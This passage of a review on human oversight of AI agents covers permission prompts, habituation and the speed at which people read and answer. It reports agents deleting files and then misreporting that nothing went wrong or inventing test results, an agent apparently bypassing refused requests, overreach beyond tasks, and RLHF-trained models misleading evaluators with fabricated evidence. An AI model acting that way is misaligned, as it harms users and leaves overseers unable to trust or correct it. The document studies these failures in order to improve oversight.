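Phones now usually ask for permission when an app first needs it, so the 17% figure is weak evidence about attention today. The confusion between a word and its consequences is less likely to have gone away, because it didn't depend on when the phone asked.

### Commands that hide their effects

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most were problem reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. They left out cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet been shown to cause harm.

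The user's review, or lack of one, contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent had acted under automatic approval, often because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the user had a prompt but it gave too little information for an informed decision. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

A long command can make a simple action hard to recognize. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a single file. Codex proposed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The edit was harmless, but a lay user would have struggled to see that. One of the answers the user could choose also let Codex edit files directly with the `sed -i` command without asking again. By choosing it, an overseer who understood this one edit could approve later edits that they would never see.

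Short commands can be even harder to judge. Rust programmers often run `cargo build`, which turns the source code of a project in the Rust language into a working program. If the project relies on a malicious component, the same command can read the user's private login key and change their terminal settings. Programmers who know Rust can't tell this from the prompt, and they may be more likely to approve the command because they recognise it as routine.

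A lay overseer who asks an agent what it has just done often won't get an accurate answer. Zhong and colleagues found that, among reports that recorded how the agent reacted to harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. One agent stated "No problems occurred" right after it had erased a file. Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

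These reports can't show how often prompts mislead people, because users post about memorable failures and not about commands that worked. They probably also underrepresent lay users, because most came from a site for programmers and because someone has to connect a missing file with an agent's command before they can report it.

The researchers' remedy is to let a command run while the file system holds back its changes, so that the user can review the actual effects instead of guessing from the command. This helps if the command deletes a file, but not if the agent has already read a password.

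### Deciding whether a request fits the task

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how 205 people in the United States decide which data an agent may use. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant. For a request such as booking a flight, they picked the data they thought the assistant would need, then decided whether to share each item always, this time, not this time or never. In a quarter of the permission questions, the researchers added data that the task didn't need.

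Because participants had already said what they thought was necessary, the researchers could compare their beliefs with their decisions:

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often the participant shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

People shared unnecessary data about twice as often when they thought the task needed it. Misjudging what the task needed may not explain the whole difference, since people who mark more items as "necessary" may also be more relaxed about sharing. The last row is also worrying, because participants shared the data more than a third of the time even when they correctly thought it was unnecessary.

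No participant made the right choice about every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of items. They seem to have relied partly on how sensitive the data sounded. They often withheld social security numbers that a task needed (46%) and overshared the name of a Slack workspace (89%). Sharing a workspace name is unlikely to do much damage, but judging data by how sensitive it sounds would be harmful with the invoice agent described earlier, whose dangerous file had the dull name report.csv.

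The study used imaginary data, so people might be more careful with their own. But the researchers asked about privacy at the start and warned participants in every permission question that the agent or its tools might collect too much. Without those reminders, people might well share more. Some of the "mistakes" are also debatable, because the researchers decided what each task needed. A parent who won't give an assistant their child's name may be making a reasonable choice.

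Wu, Yang and colleagues then built a model that predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Such a model could save people from answering many prompts, but the score measures agreement with the participant, so even a perfect predictor would repeat any mistakes the participant made.

### How much expertise helps

Even software practitioners, who know the terminology and can often inspect a command's effects, have trouble overseeing agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The lower estimate is probably more accurate, because the interviewees had more room to explain themselves and the survey relied on self-assessment. One interviewee who knew the basic principles of machine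 learning still wanted to understand better what his coding tool did "under the hood".

Of the survey respondents who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. Repetition is part of the reason, but practitioners also use shortcuts because they can't fully assess what an agent is about to do. Some look mainly at the file name, for example.

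Asking whether a request fits the task is one of the better shortcuts. In the survey, 67% of respondents were less likely to approve a request that didn't match the task. The check would catch an agent that asked to read passwords while changing a font. It would help less against the planted instruction in the invoice example, because the user had asked the agent to send a file to the auditor.

Fit is also hard to express as a permission. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. It had stayed within its permissions but gone beyond the request, which is known as overreach. Individual approval prompts don't reliably stop this either. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Yan in which people explicitly approved most of the overreach.

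Another interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals. It may equally have found a legitimate way to do the job, as agents often do after a refusal, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

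A "no" to `python3 setup.py` is ambiguous in the same way. The shop owner might mean "don't run that file" or "don't install anything on my computer". If the agent then runs the file's commands one by one in the terminal, it complies with the first meaning but not the second. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A lay user could make that choice without knowing Python, since it depends on what they want.

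### When hurried judgments train the model

People also judge an AI system's work before its release. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve wrong answers that look right, training can reward the model for giving convincing answers even when they are wrong.

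Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now well out of date. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about long passages. Each evaluator saw the passage, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests for it. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions, and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

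After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The researchers also counted how often people accepted an answer that was wrong, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
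| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings from general chatbot use | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. The trained models produced more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed the few simple tests that evaluators had time to write. These evaluators had relevant skills, so the experiment is mainly about people who are short of time. Wen and colleagues didn't test how the results would change with less skilled evaluators.

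The explanation for these results is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. Training under these conditions can teach a model to give convincing answers but not correct ones. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either.

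Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the one based on general chatbot ratings, with a newer model and the full passages. In this rerun, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people. The original experiment is therefore still good evidence that hurried people can be much worse at judging one model's mistakes than another's, but weak evidence that ordinary training, with enough information, makes models misleading in this way.

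### Debate as help for lay judges

If a person can't check an answer alone, AI systems might help by debating it. Two systems defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. In theory, a false answer should be harder to defend when a capable opponent is trying to expose it. Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. An agent that explains why its own request should go ahead is more like the single adviser.

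In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, judge claims about the disease. GPT-4o acted either as opposing debaters or as a single adviser. It had reference sources to cite, and the judges could question it over three rounds. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy stayed at about 60% with the single adviser.

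In the 140 sessions where a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of judges still had the right answer at the end. Debate beat the adviser by 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views, but by only 4.7 points among sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges remained overconfident after debates, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

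Newer models produced a similar pattern on less familiar subjects. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 non-experts on topics including supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to mean much.

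The improvement was modest. After the debate, judges still chose the wrong one of two statements more than four times in ten, while guessing would have made them wrong half the time. The study was designed so that about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. When the final question concerned a related point that the debaters hadn't discussed, accuracy was 58.4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

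Judges' confidence partly predicted their accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments reached that level. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not measurably improve accuracy.

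Handing the decision to a weaker AI judge gave inconsistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues got better results with AI judges that imitated people of different backgrounds. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, higher than the human judges.

In earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge without a debate. A larger gap in ability isn't always better, however. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but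 every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

Developers can also use debate during training, so that a judge hears objections before rewarding an answer. The results so far are mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, debate training led to less exploitation of flawed rewards than ordinary AI feedback did in one 2026 experiment. In another, debate training improved answers to mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker AI judge.

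The human judges in these two studies assessed factual claims, not approval prompts. If the shop owner were asked to approve `python3 setup.py`, a debater that had read the file could point to the line that sends away the customer list, and the owner could probably follow that. If neither debater had read the file, they could offer only general arguments about setup scripts. In either case, neither debater could know better than the owner what the owner wanted from the gallery. Debate also takes time, with sessions in the COVID-19 study averaging about 11 minutes. That may be acceptable before an agent deletes a company's archive, but not before each of the hundreds of commands in a long coding session.

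## Attention after many prompts

An overseer who can judge any single request well may still stop looking at requests when there are many. Zhong and colleagues describe users who turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Users who leave prompts on have to read each one with the same care, even after hundreds.

Three processes make it hard to stay attentive after many prompts. In habituation, people respond less to something that keeps repeating. In the vigilance decrement, they get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In automation complacency, they check a system less because it usually works. All three can affect the same overseer in one afternoon, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

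### Habituation to a repeated dialog

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain habituation as an unconscious comparison. The brain forms a model of a warning the first time a person sees it, and responds less if the next warning matches that model. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings, and found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure.

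*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) reports the closest experiment to approval prompts. Participants answered the same pop-up dialog repeatedly until the text in one field changed. More repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. In an earlier version with many rapid repetitions, only 14% noticed the change immediately. An agent's prompts are similar, since the box and buttons stay the same and only a line of text distinguishes a dangerous command from a harmless one.

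Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tried designs that drew attention to the field. Some lost their effect with repetition, but the two that forced people to interact with the changed text did not.

Those experiments were short and artificial. Vance and colleagues followed people for longer, first with brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight. In a second experiment, people who installed apps on their mobile devices over three weeks heeded warnings about the apps' permissions less and less. The decline was slower when the warnings kept changing appearance, by adding a symbol, turning red, wobbling or growing. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), published by the researchers' university, puts the benefit of the changes at 20 percent.

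Even a new user of an agent may bring habits from earlier warnings. In an earlier study that Vance and colleagues review, people remembered their answers to previous warnings and gave the same answers to new ones, even when the risk was different.

### Watching for something rare

Norman Mackworth ran the founding experiments on vigilance in the 1940s, at the request of Britain's Royal Air Force. Participants watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it skipped ahead. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. People who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully.

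Mackworth's participants had a task similar to watching an agent work live, where nearly everything on the screen is fine and the overseer has to catch the one step that is wrong. A prompt that changed colour would not have helped them, because they had no dialog to dismiss.

### Trusting a system that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people in four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The system's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied.

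When monitoring was the participants' only task, they noticed failures very efficiently however reliable the system was, so time alone doesn't explain the result. People stopped checking when they had something else to do and the automation gave them no reason to look again. People who hand work to an agent are often in the same position.

Complacency can grow as a system improves. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. If an AI agent makes fewer mistakes, its overseer may therefore be less ready for the next one.

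### What hospitals learned from false alarms

Hospitals have used something like approval prompts for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug that could interact with another, the software shows an alert, and the doctor can cancel the prescription or override the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports 7,098 alerts among 92,272 orders at one hospital. Doctors overrode 92% of the alerts. Three early studies found override rates of 58%, 88% and 95%, and more recent ones found 91% to 96%.

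The doctors were often right to override the alerts, even though those numbers look like negligence. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* lists a lack of clinical relevance as a common reason for overriding. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode exactly those alerts would have had a 92% override rate without making a mistake.

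But about four of the 48 did matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm. The medical centre withdrew its system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new system more readily.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

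Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. That may well be true, but the figure doesn't prove it, because people who read every prompt might also approve most of them. A 92% override rate doesn't prove that a doctor is careless for the same reason.

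Let *b* be the share of requests that deserve a no, *c* the share of those that the overseer refuses, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that the overseer refuses anyway, perhaps after a change of mind. Then:

approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

Many combinations of the three give 97%. Each of these invented overseers sees 1,000 prompts and approves 970:

| Bad requests | How the overseer decides | Bad requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | Bad requests approved |
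|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Judges every request correctly | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | Refuses 3% at random | about 1 | about 29 | about 29 |
| 100 | Catches three bad requests in ten | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 1 | Misses it, but refuses 30 others out of preference | 0 | 30 | 1 |

A reviewer's approval rate alone doesn't show whether they are catching bad requests. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them all, but so does a reviewer who refuses 3% at random and lets nearly all the bad ones through.

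In practice, seriously harmful requests are probably much rarer than 3%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in a large sample from its public programming interface were irreversible, and many of those, such as emails to customers, were presumably intended. Reversible actions can also do harm, so this is only a rough guide. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. An overseer who catches every dangerous request and refuses nothing else approves 99.9%, and one who catches none approves 100%. That difference of 0.1 percentage points would be too small to notice, because people also refuse requests for harmless reasons, such as wanting a different file name.

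Waiting for dangerous requests to turn up would also take a long time. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, researchers would need about a million prompts to observe 1,000 dangerous ones, and someone would have to identify them. A planted test avoids both problems, because the researchers choose when the dangerous request appears and already know the right answer.

### One dangerous command in each session

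Anthropic ran such a test in 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

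Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
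|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester's refusal or a block from auto mode had been enough to stop a command, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, about half a percentage point more than with auto mode alone.

Testers also did worse than usual on the commands that auto mode missed, refusing only 6 of 116 (about 5%), compared with 13.6% of all the planted commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands auto mode missed were harder for people as well, so human review may catch fewer of them than the overall refusal rate implies.

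### How far to trust the result

The testers had little to lose, and a developer whose own database is at risk might check more carefully than someone paid to complete a session in a test environment. Some testers may have read the command, assumed that the study's organisers wouldn't let it do damage, and approved it. Anthropic would have counted them the same as people who never read it. But knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made the testers more careful.

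It's also unclear how much the testers knew. They are "professional testers" in the article's text but developers in its chart caption. Anthropic published no breakdown by expertise or disability, so the 13.6% could combine quite different rates for people who understood the command and people who didn't.

It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused during the study. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In earlier tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents used by Anthropic employees, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%. But in those tests it also missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents overreaching. Real overreach is often less obvious than a "clearly dangerous" command, so the planted commands may have made auto mode look more reliable than it is.

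Anthropic also had a product to support, and it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual subscribers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his programming blog, Willison (2026) accepted that constant confirmation leads people to click without checking. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim about attacks hidden in material that the agent reads.

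These limits make the exact figures doubtful, but their effect would have to be very large to reverse the comparison. Even if having something at stake had tripled the testers' refusals, they would have stopped only 41%. The result is much weaker evidence about careful people. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that this was "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care.

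Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use, but that comparison is less convincing. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, perhaps partly according to the task, and the rates cover only flagged sessions.

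### How much of the failure comes from repetition

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Auto mode's rate stayed about the same.

The drop fits habituation, because the testers had seen the same kind of box dozens of times. It also fits a vigilance decrement, because more prompts usually mean more time, and complacency, because the earlier commands had presumably caused no trouble. The experiment can't separate these three explanations. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the point at which each tester saw the command was random. If it wasn't, the drop may have occurred because the people who got through 50 prompts included more of those who clicked quickly from the start.

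Repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures, though, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some probably brought habits from years of other dialogs. Others may not have understood the command, or may have looked at it and misjudged it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found this last kind of failure in a study of 36 people overseeing agents. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. More attention wouldn't have helped much if they were checking the wrong thing.

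Warning people about the dangers doesn't seem to be enough either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may still hear about more incidents in ways the adjustment didn't capture, so the knowledge itself probably doesn't make people careless. But the survey doesn't support the idea that hearing about incidents leads people to review actions more closely.

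When repeated prompts reduce an overseer's attention, asking more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited supply that every prompt uses. In the model, safety rises at first as the system asks about more actions, then falls as routine requests use up the attention needed for dangerous ones.

The testers' refusal rates give a rough sense of the trade-off. Suppose users refuse 5% of the dangerous actions they are asked about when a system asks about everything, and 17% when it asks about only a few actions. The selective system would then stop more dangerous actions overall if it asked about more than 29% of them (0.05 ÷ 0.17), so it would do better even with a filter that missed two-thirds of them. This mostly reflects how poor a 5% refusal rate is, rather than how good the filter is, since both systems would let most of the harm through.

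### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Anthropic takes the gap as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. They may, perhaps partly because a dialog that appears once in a task gives them less chance to habituate than one that appears fifty times.

Plans also give the user more to judge than single commands do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Of the common formats, only a bare "Allow this action?" gives the user less information, while plans and previews of file changes give the most. People may approve single commands because the prompt gives them nothing to object to.

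Even with equal scrutiny, users would reject plans more often than single steps because plans have more parts. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection among *n* steps would be 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or 39% for 16 steps. Real objections aren't independent and many plans are shorter, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it shows how the same level of care could produce very different refusal rates.

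A rejected plan also may not have been dangerous, because users often just want a different approach. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% chose the agent's misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, 54% chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Users can correct a misunderstanding when they review the plan, before the work starts, and should then have less reason to refuse the individual commands that follow. The 39% therefore shows that people do use their chance to correct an agent's direction, but it would take another planted test to find out whether they would catch a harmful step buried in a plan.

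### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who use an agent a lot tend to stop answering prompts altogether. In its February 2026 study of usage, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

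Anthropic suggests that users oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. A beginner approves each action and so has little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong, so on this view fewer approvals don't mean less oversight.

That may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence of watchfulness. Someone who has turned off approvals can no longer refuse a bad action at a prompt, so interrupting is the main way left to stop one. Users most often interrupted to give technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had had enough help. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving every action.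 People who found the agent frustrating may also have left long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may differ from the beginners in more than practice. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, not growing trust.

After the change, an overseer who no longer answers prompts can't become habituated to them, but now has to spot rare mistakes in mostly good work, as Mackworth's participants did, and often while doing something else, as in the flight simulator. Software developers can at least run the program afterwards to see whether it works. Anthropic expects the change to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

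### People with attention difficulties or fatigue

There is very little direct evidence about how attention difficulties or fatigue affect approvals. This is a serious gap because many adults have difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions.

The term "approval fatigue" can hide the lack of evidence about fatigue itself. Anthropic uses it for people who stop paying close attention to what they approve. This describes a pattern of clicking and doesn't measure tiredness or cover people whose illness leaves them exhausted before the first prompt. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* states that overload and fatigue worsen automation complacency, but it is a review of bias in medical AI and doesn't test the claim.

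A person who struggles to concentrate would probably miss more of the dangerous requests, and start missing them sooner. But the size of the effect is unknown and may differ between conditions. Someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), someone with a brain injury and someone at the end of a night shift may fail in different ways. The average from the 1,053 testers can't show these differences, because each person saw only one planted command and the average could hide a group that misses nearly all of them. To find such a group, a study would need to give each person several planted commands at random positions and include enough disabled participants to compare.

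Some remedies for habituation could make prompts harder to use. A blind overseer won't notice that a dialog has turned red or is wobbling unless its sound or wording changes too, and the movement may distract a person who already finds it hard to concentrate. An older experiment that Vance and colleagues review found that people ignored a risky warning less often when its buttons kept changing places. Someone who uses a magnifier or steps through the controls with a switch would have to find the right button again every time. The designs that best resisted habituation in the experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues forced people to interact with the text, which probably takes the most effort for those who type or read slowly.

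## Reading speed, deadlines and the chance to stop an agent

An overseer who pays full attention and would judge a request correctly can still answer too late. The answer takes time at several points, and the total has to fit within whatever the agent or the situation allows:

time to notice + time to read + time to check + time to decide + time to enter the answer ≤ time available

If the agent waits for an answer before acting, the overseer can take as long as they like. If the agent is already acting, there may be no fixed limit, but every second of delay lets it do more. If the prompt expires, time spent reading it leaves less time to check the action. Someone who needs 50 seconds to read a prompt with a one-minute limit has ten seconds left for everything else, including opening the file that the agent wants to send.

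### How fast people read and listen

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), a review of 190 studies, found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. Older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower. Textbooks have often given 300 words per minute as the normal rate, and a designer who relied on that figure would give the average reader about a fifth too little time. All these rates are for ordinary prose, and a command like `git clean -fdx` takes much longer to understand than to read.

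Franzen, Stark and Johnson (2021), in *Individuals with dyslexia use a different visual sampling strategy to read text*, compared 35 adults with dyslexia and 32 without as they read passages of about 150 words. The median speed was 178 words per minute for those with dyslexia and 248 for those without. Both groups did about equally well on a short question after each passage, and a typeface designed for dyslexic readers made no reliable difference to speed. The questions were easy and the participants were mostly in their early twenties, so this is a limited test of understanding, but the results suggest that many people with dyslexia need a longer time limit more than they need a simpler prompt. Eckert, Hartwigsen and Turker (2025), in *Cognitive–Linguistic Profiles of German Adults with Dyslexia*, also found slower reading among adults with dyslexia in German, where spelling is much more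 regular than in English.

Listening can be as fast as reading. Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner (2021), in *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, tested how fast 1,409 people could understand synthetic speech. The average was 301 words per minute for visually impaired participants and 297 for sighted ones. Visually impaired participants differed widely by age. Those under 45 typically understood the fastest speech of any group, and those over 45 the slowest. Fewer than half of the visually impaired participants used a screen reader, so their average understates what practised users can do. Some practised users set their screen readers to 500 words per minute, while newly blind people tend to prefer 120 to 180, which is close to normal speech.

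The test used single words and short sentences, such as "Do all animals speak fluent French?" A file path is harder to follow in fast speech, because one misheard character can change which file it refers to. Visually impaired participants also took longer to answer the questions, probably because their screen readers had to read out every option. So someone who can follow fast speech may still take longer to reach the Deny button.

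### How fast people can answer

Disabled people's speeds differ most from everyone else's in text entry. *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments* (Koester and Arthanat) combined the results of 39 studies. People who type with their eyes usually enter 5 to 10 words per minute, according to *40 Years of Eye Typing* (Hamid and Kristensson, 2024). A touch typist without a disability averages 56, according to Koester Performance Research's *Text entry rate for people with physical disabilities*. The last column below shows how long entering a five-word correction, such as "No, send only the totals", would take.

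| Method | Words per minute | Time for five words |
|---|---|---|
| Touch typing, no disability | 56 | 5 seconds |
| Dictation | 15.4 | 19 seconds |
| Physical keyboard | 12.5 | 24 seconds |
| Eye typing | 5–10 | 30–60 seconds |
| On-screen keyboard with a pointer | 4.2 | 71 seconds |
| On-screen keyboard with one or two switches | 1.7 | 3 minutes |

Individual speeds in the review varied widely around these averages, from 3.5 to 32.2 words per minute with dictation and from 1.2 to 48 with a physical keyboard.

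A plain yes or no should be much quicker because it needs no typing, but a switch user still has to wait for a moving highlight to reach the right control. Step times ranged from 0.6 to 2 seconds in the studies in Koester and Arthanat's review that reported them. At 1.5 seconds a step, the tenth control takes 15 seconds to reach, and a missed press can mean waiting another full round. A designer could save most of that time by starting the highlight on the prompt's buttons.

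People may decide differently when explaining a correction takes much longer than saying "no". If an agent picks the wrong attachment, a touch typist can say what to send instead in five seconds, while someone who types with a switch needs three minutes. The switch user might reasonably just refuse, or approve something that is nearly right.

People who control a computer with their eyes have another problem, because they also need their eyes to read. Most eye-typing systems select a key once the user has looked at it for a set time. Hamid and Kristensson explain that a shorter time makes typing faster but produces more false selections. On an approval prompt, someone could approve an action just by looking at the word "Approve" for too long. A second confirmation would catch this mistake but take more time.

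### One prompt with a one-minute limit

Suppose a prompt contains 100 words and the overseer has to read another 50 in the attached file before deciding. The example below uses the reading and listening speeds above, but the other times are invented. It assumes that everyone takes five seconds to notice the prompt and five to decide, and has to operate two controls, one to open the file and one to answer.

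| Overseer | Notice and decide | Take in 150 words | Operate controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reader with a mouse | 10 s | 38 s | 2 s | 50 s |
| Reader with dyslexia and a mouse | 10 s | 51 s | 2 s | 63 s |
| Screen reader at 301 words per minute | 10 s | 30 s | 10 s | 50 s |
| Screen reader at 150 words per minute | 10 s | 60 s | 10 s | 80 s |
| Average reader with a single switch | 10 s | 38 s | 30 s | 78 s |

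With a 60-second limit, only the average reader with a mouse and the fast listener finish. The others run out of time for different reasons, so no single change to the prompt would help them all, though removing the limit would help everyone. For example, cutting the text to 75 words would bring the slower listener down to 50 seconds, but the switch user would still need 59, which leaves no time to correct a missed press.

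### From one prompt to fifty

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log. At those medians, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the conventional prompt and 32 minutes with the full log. Both totals are probably too low, because a few very long decisions can push the average well above the median, and because neither total includes the time overseers need to return to their previous task.

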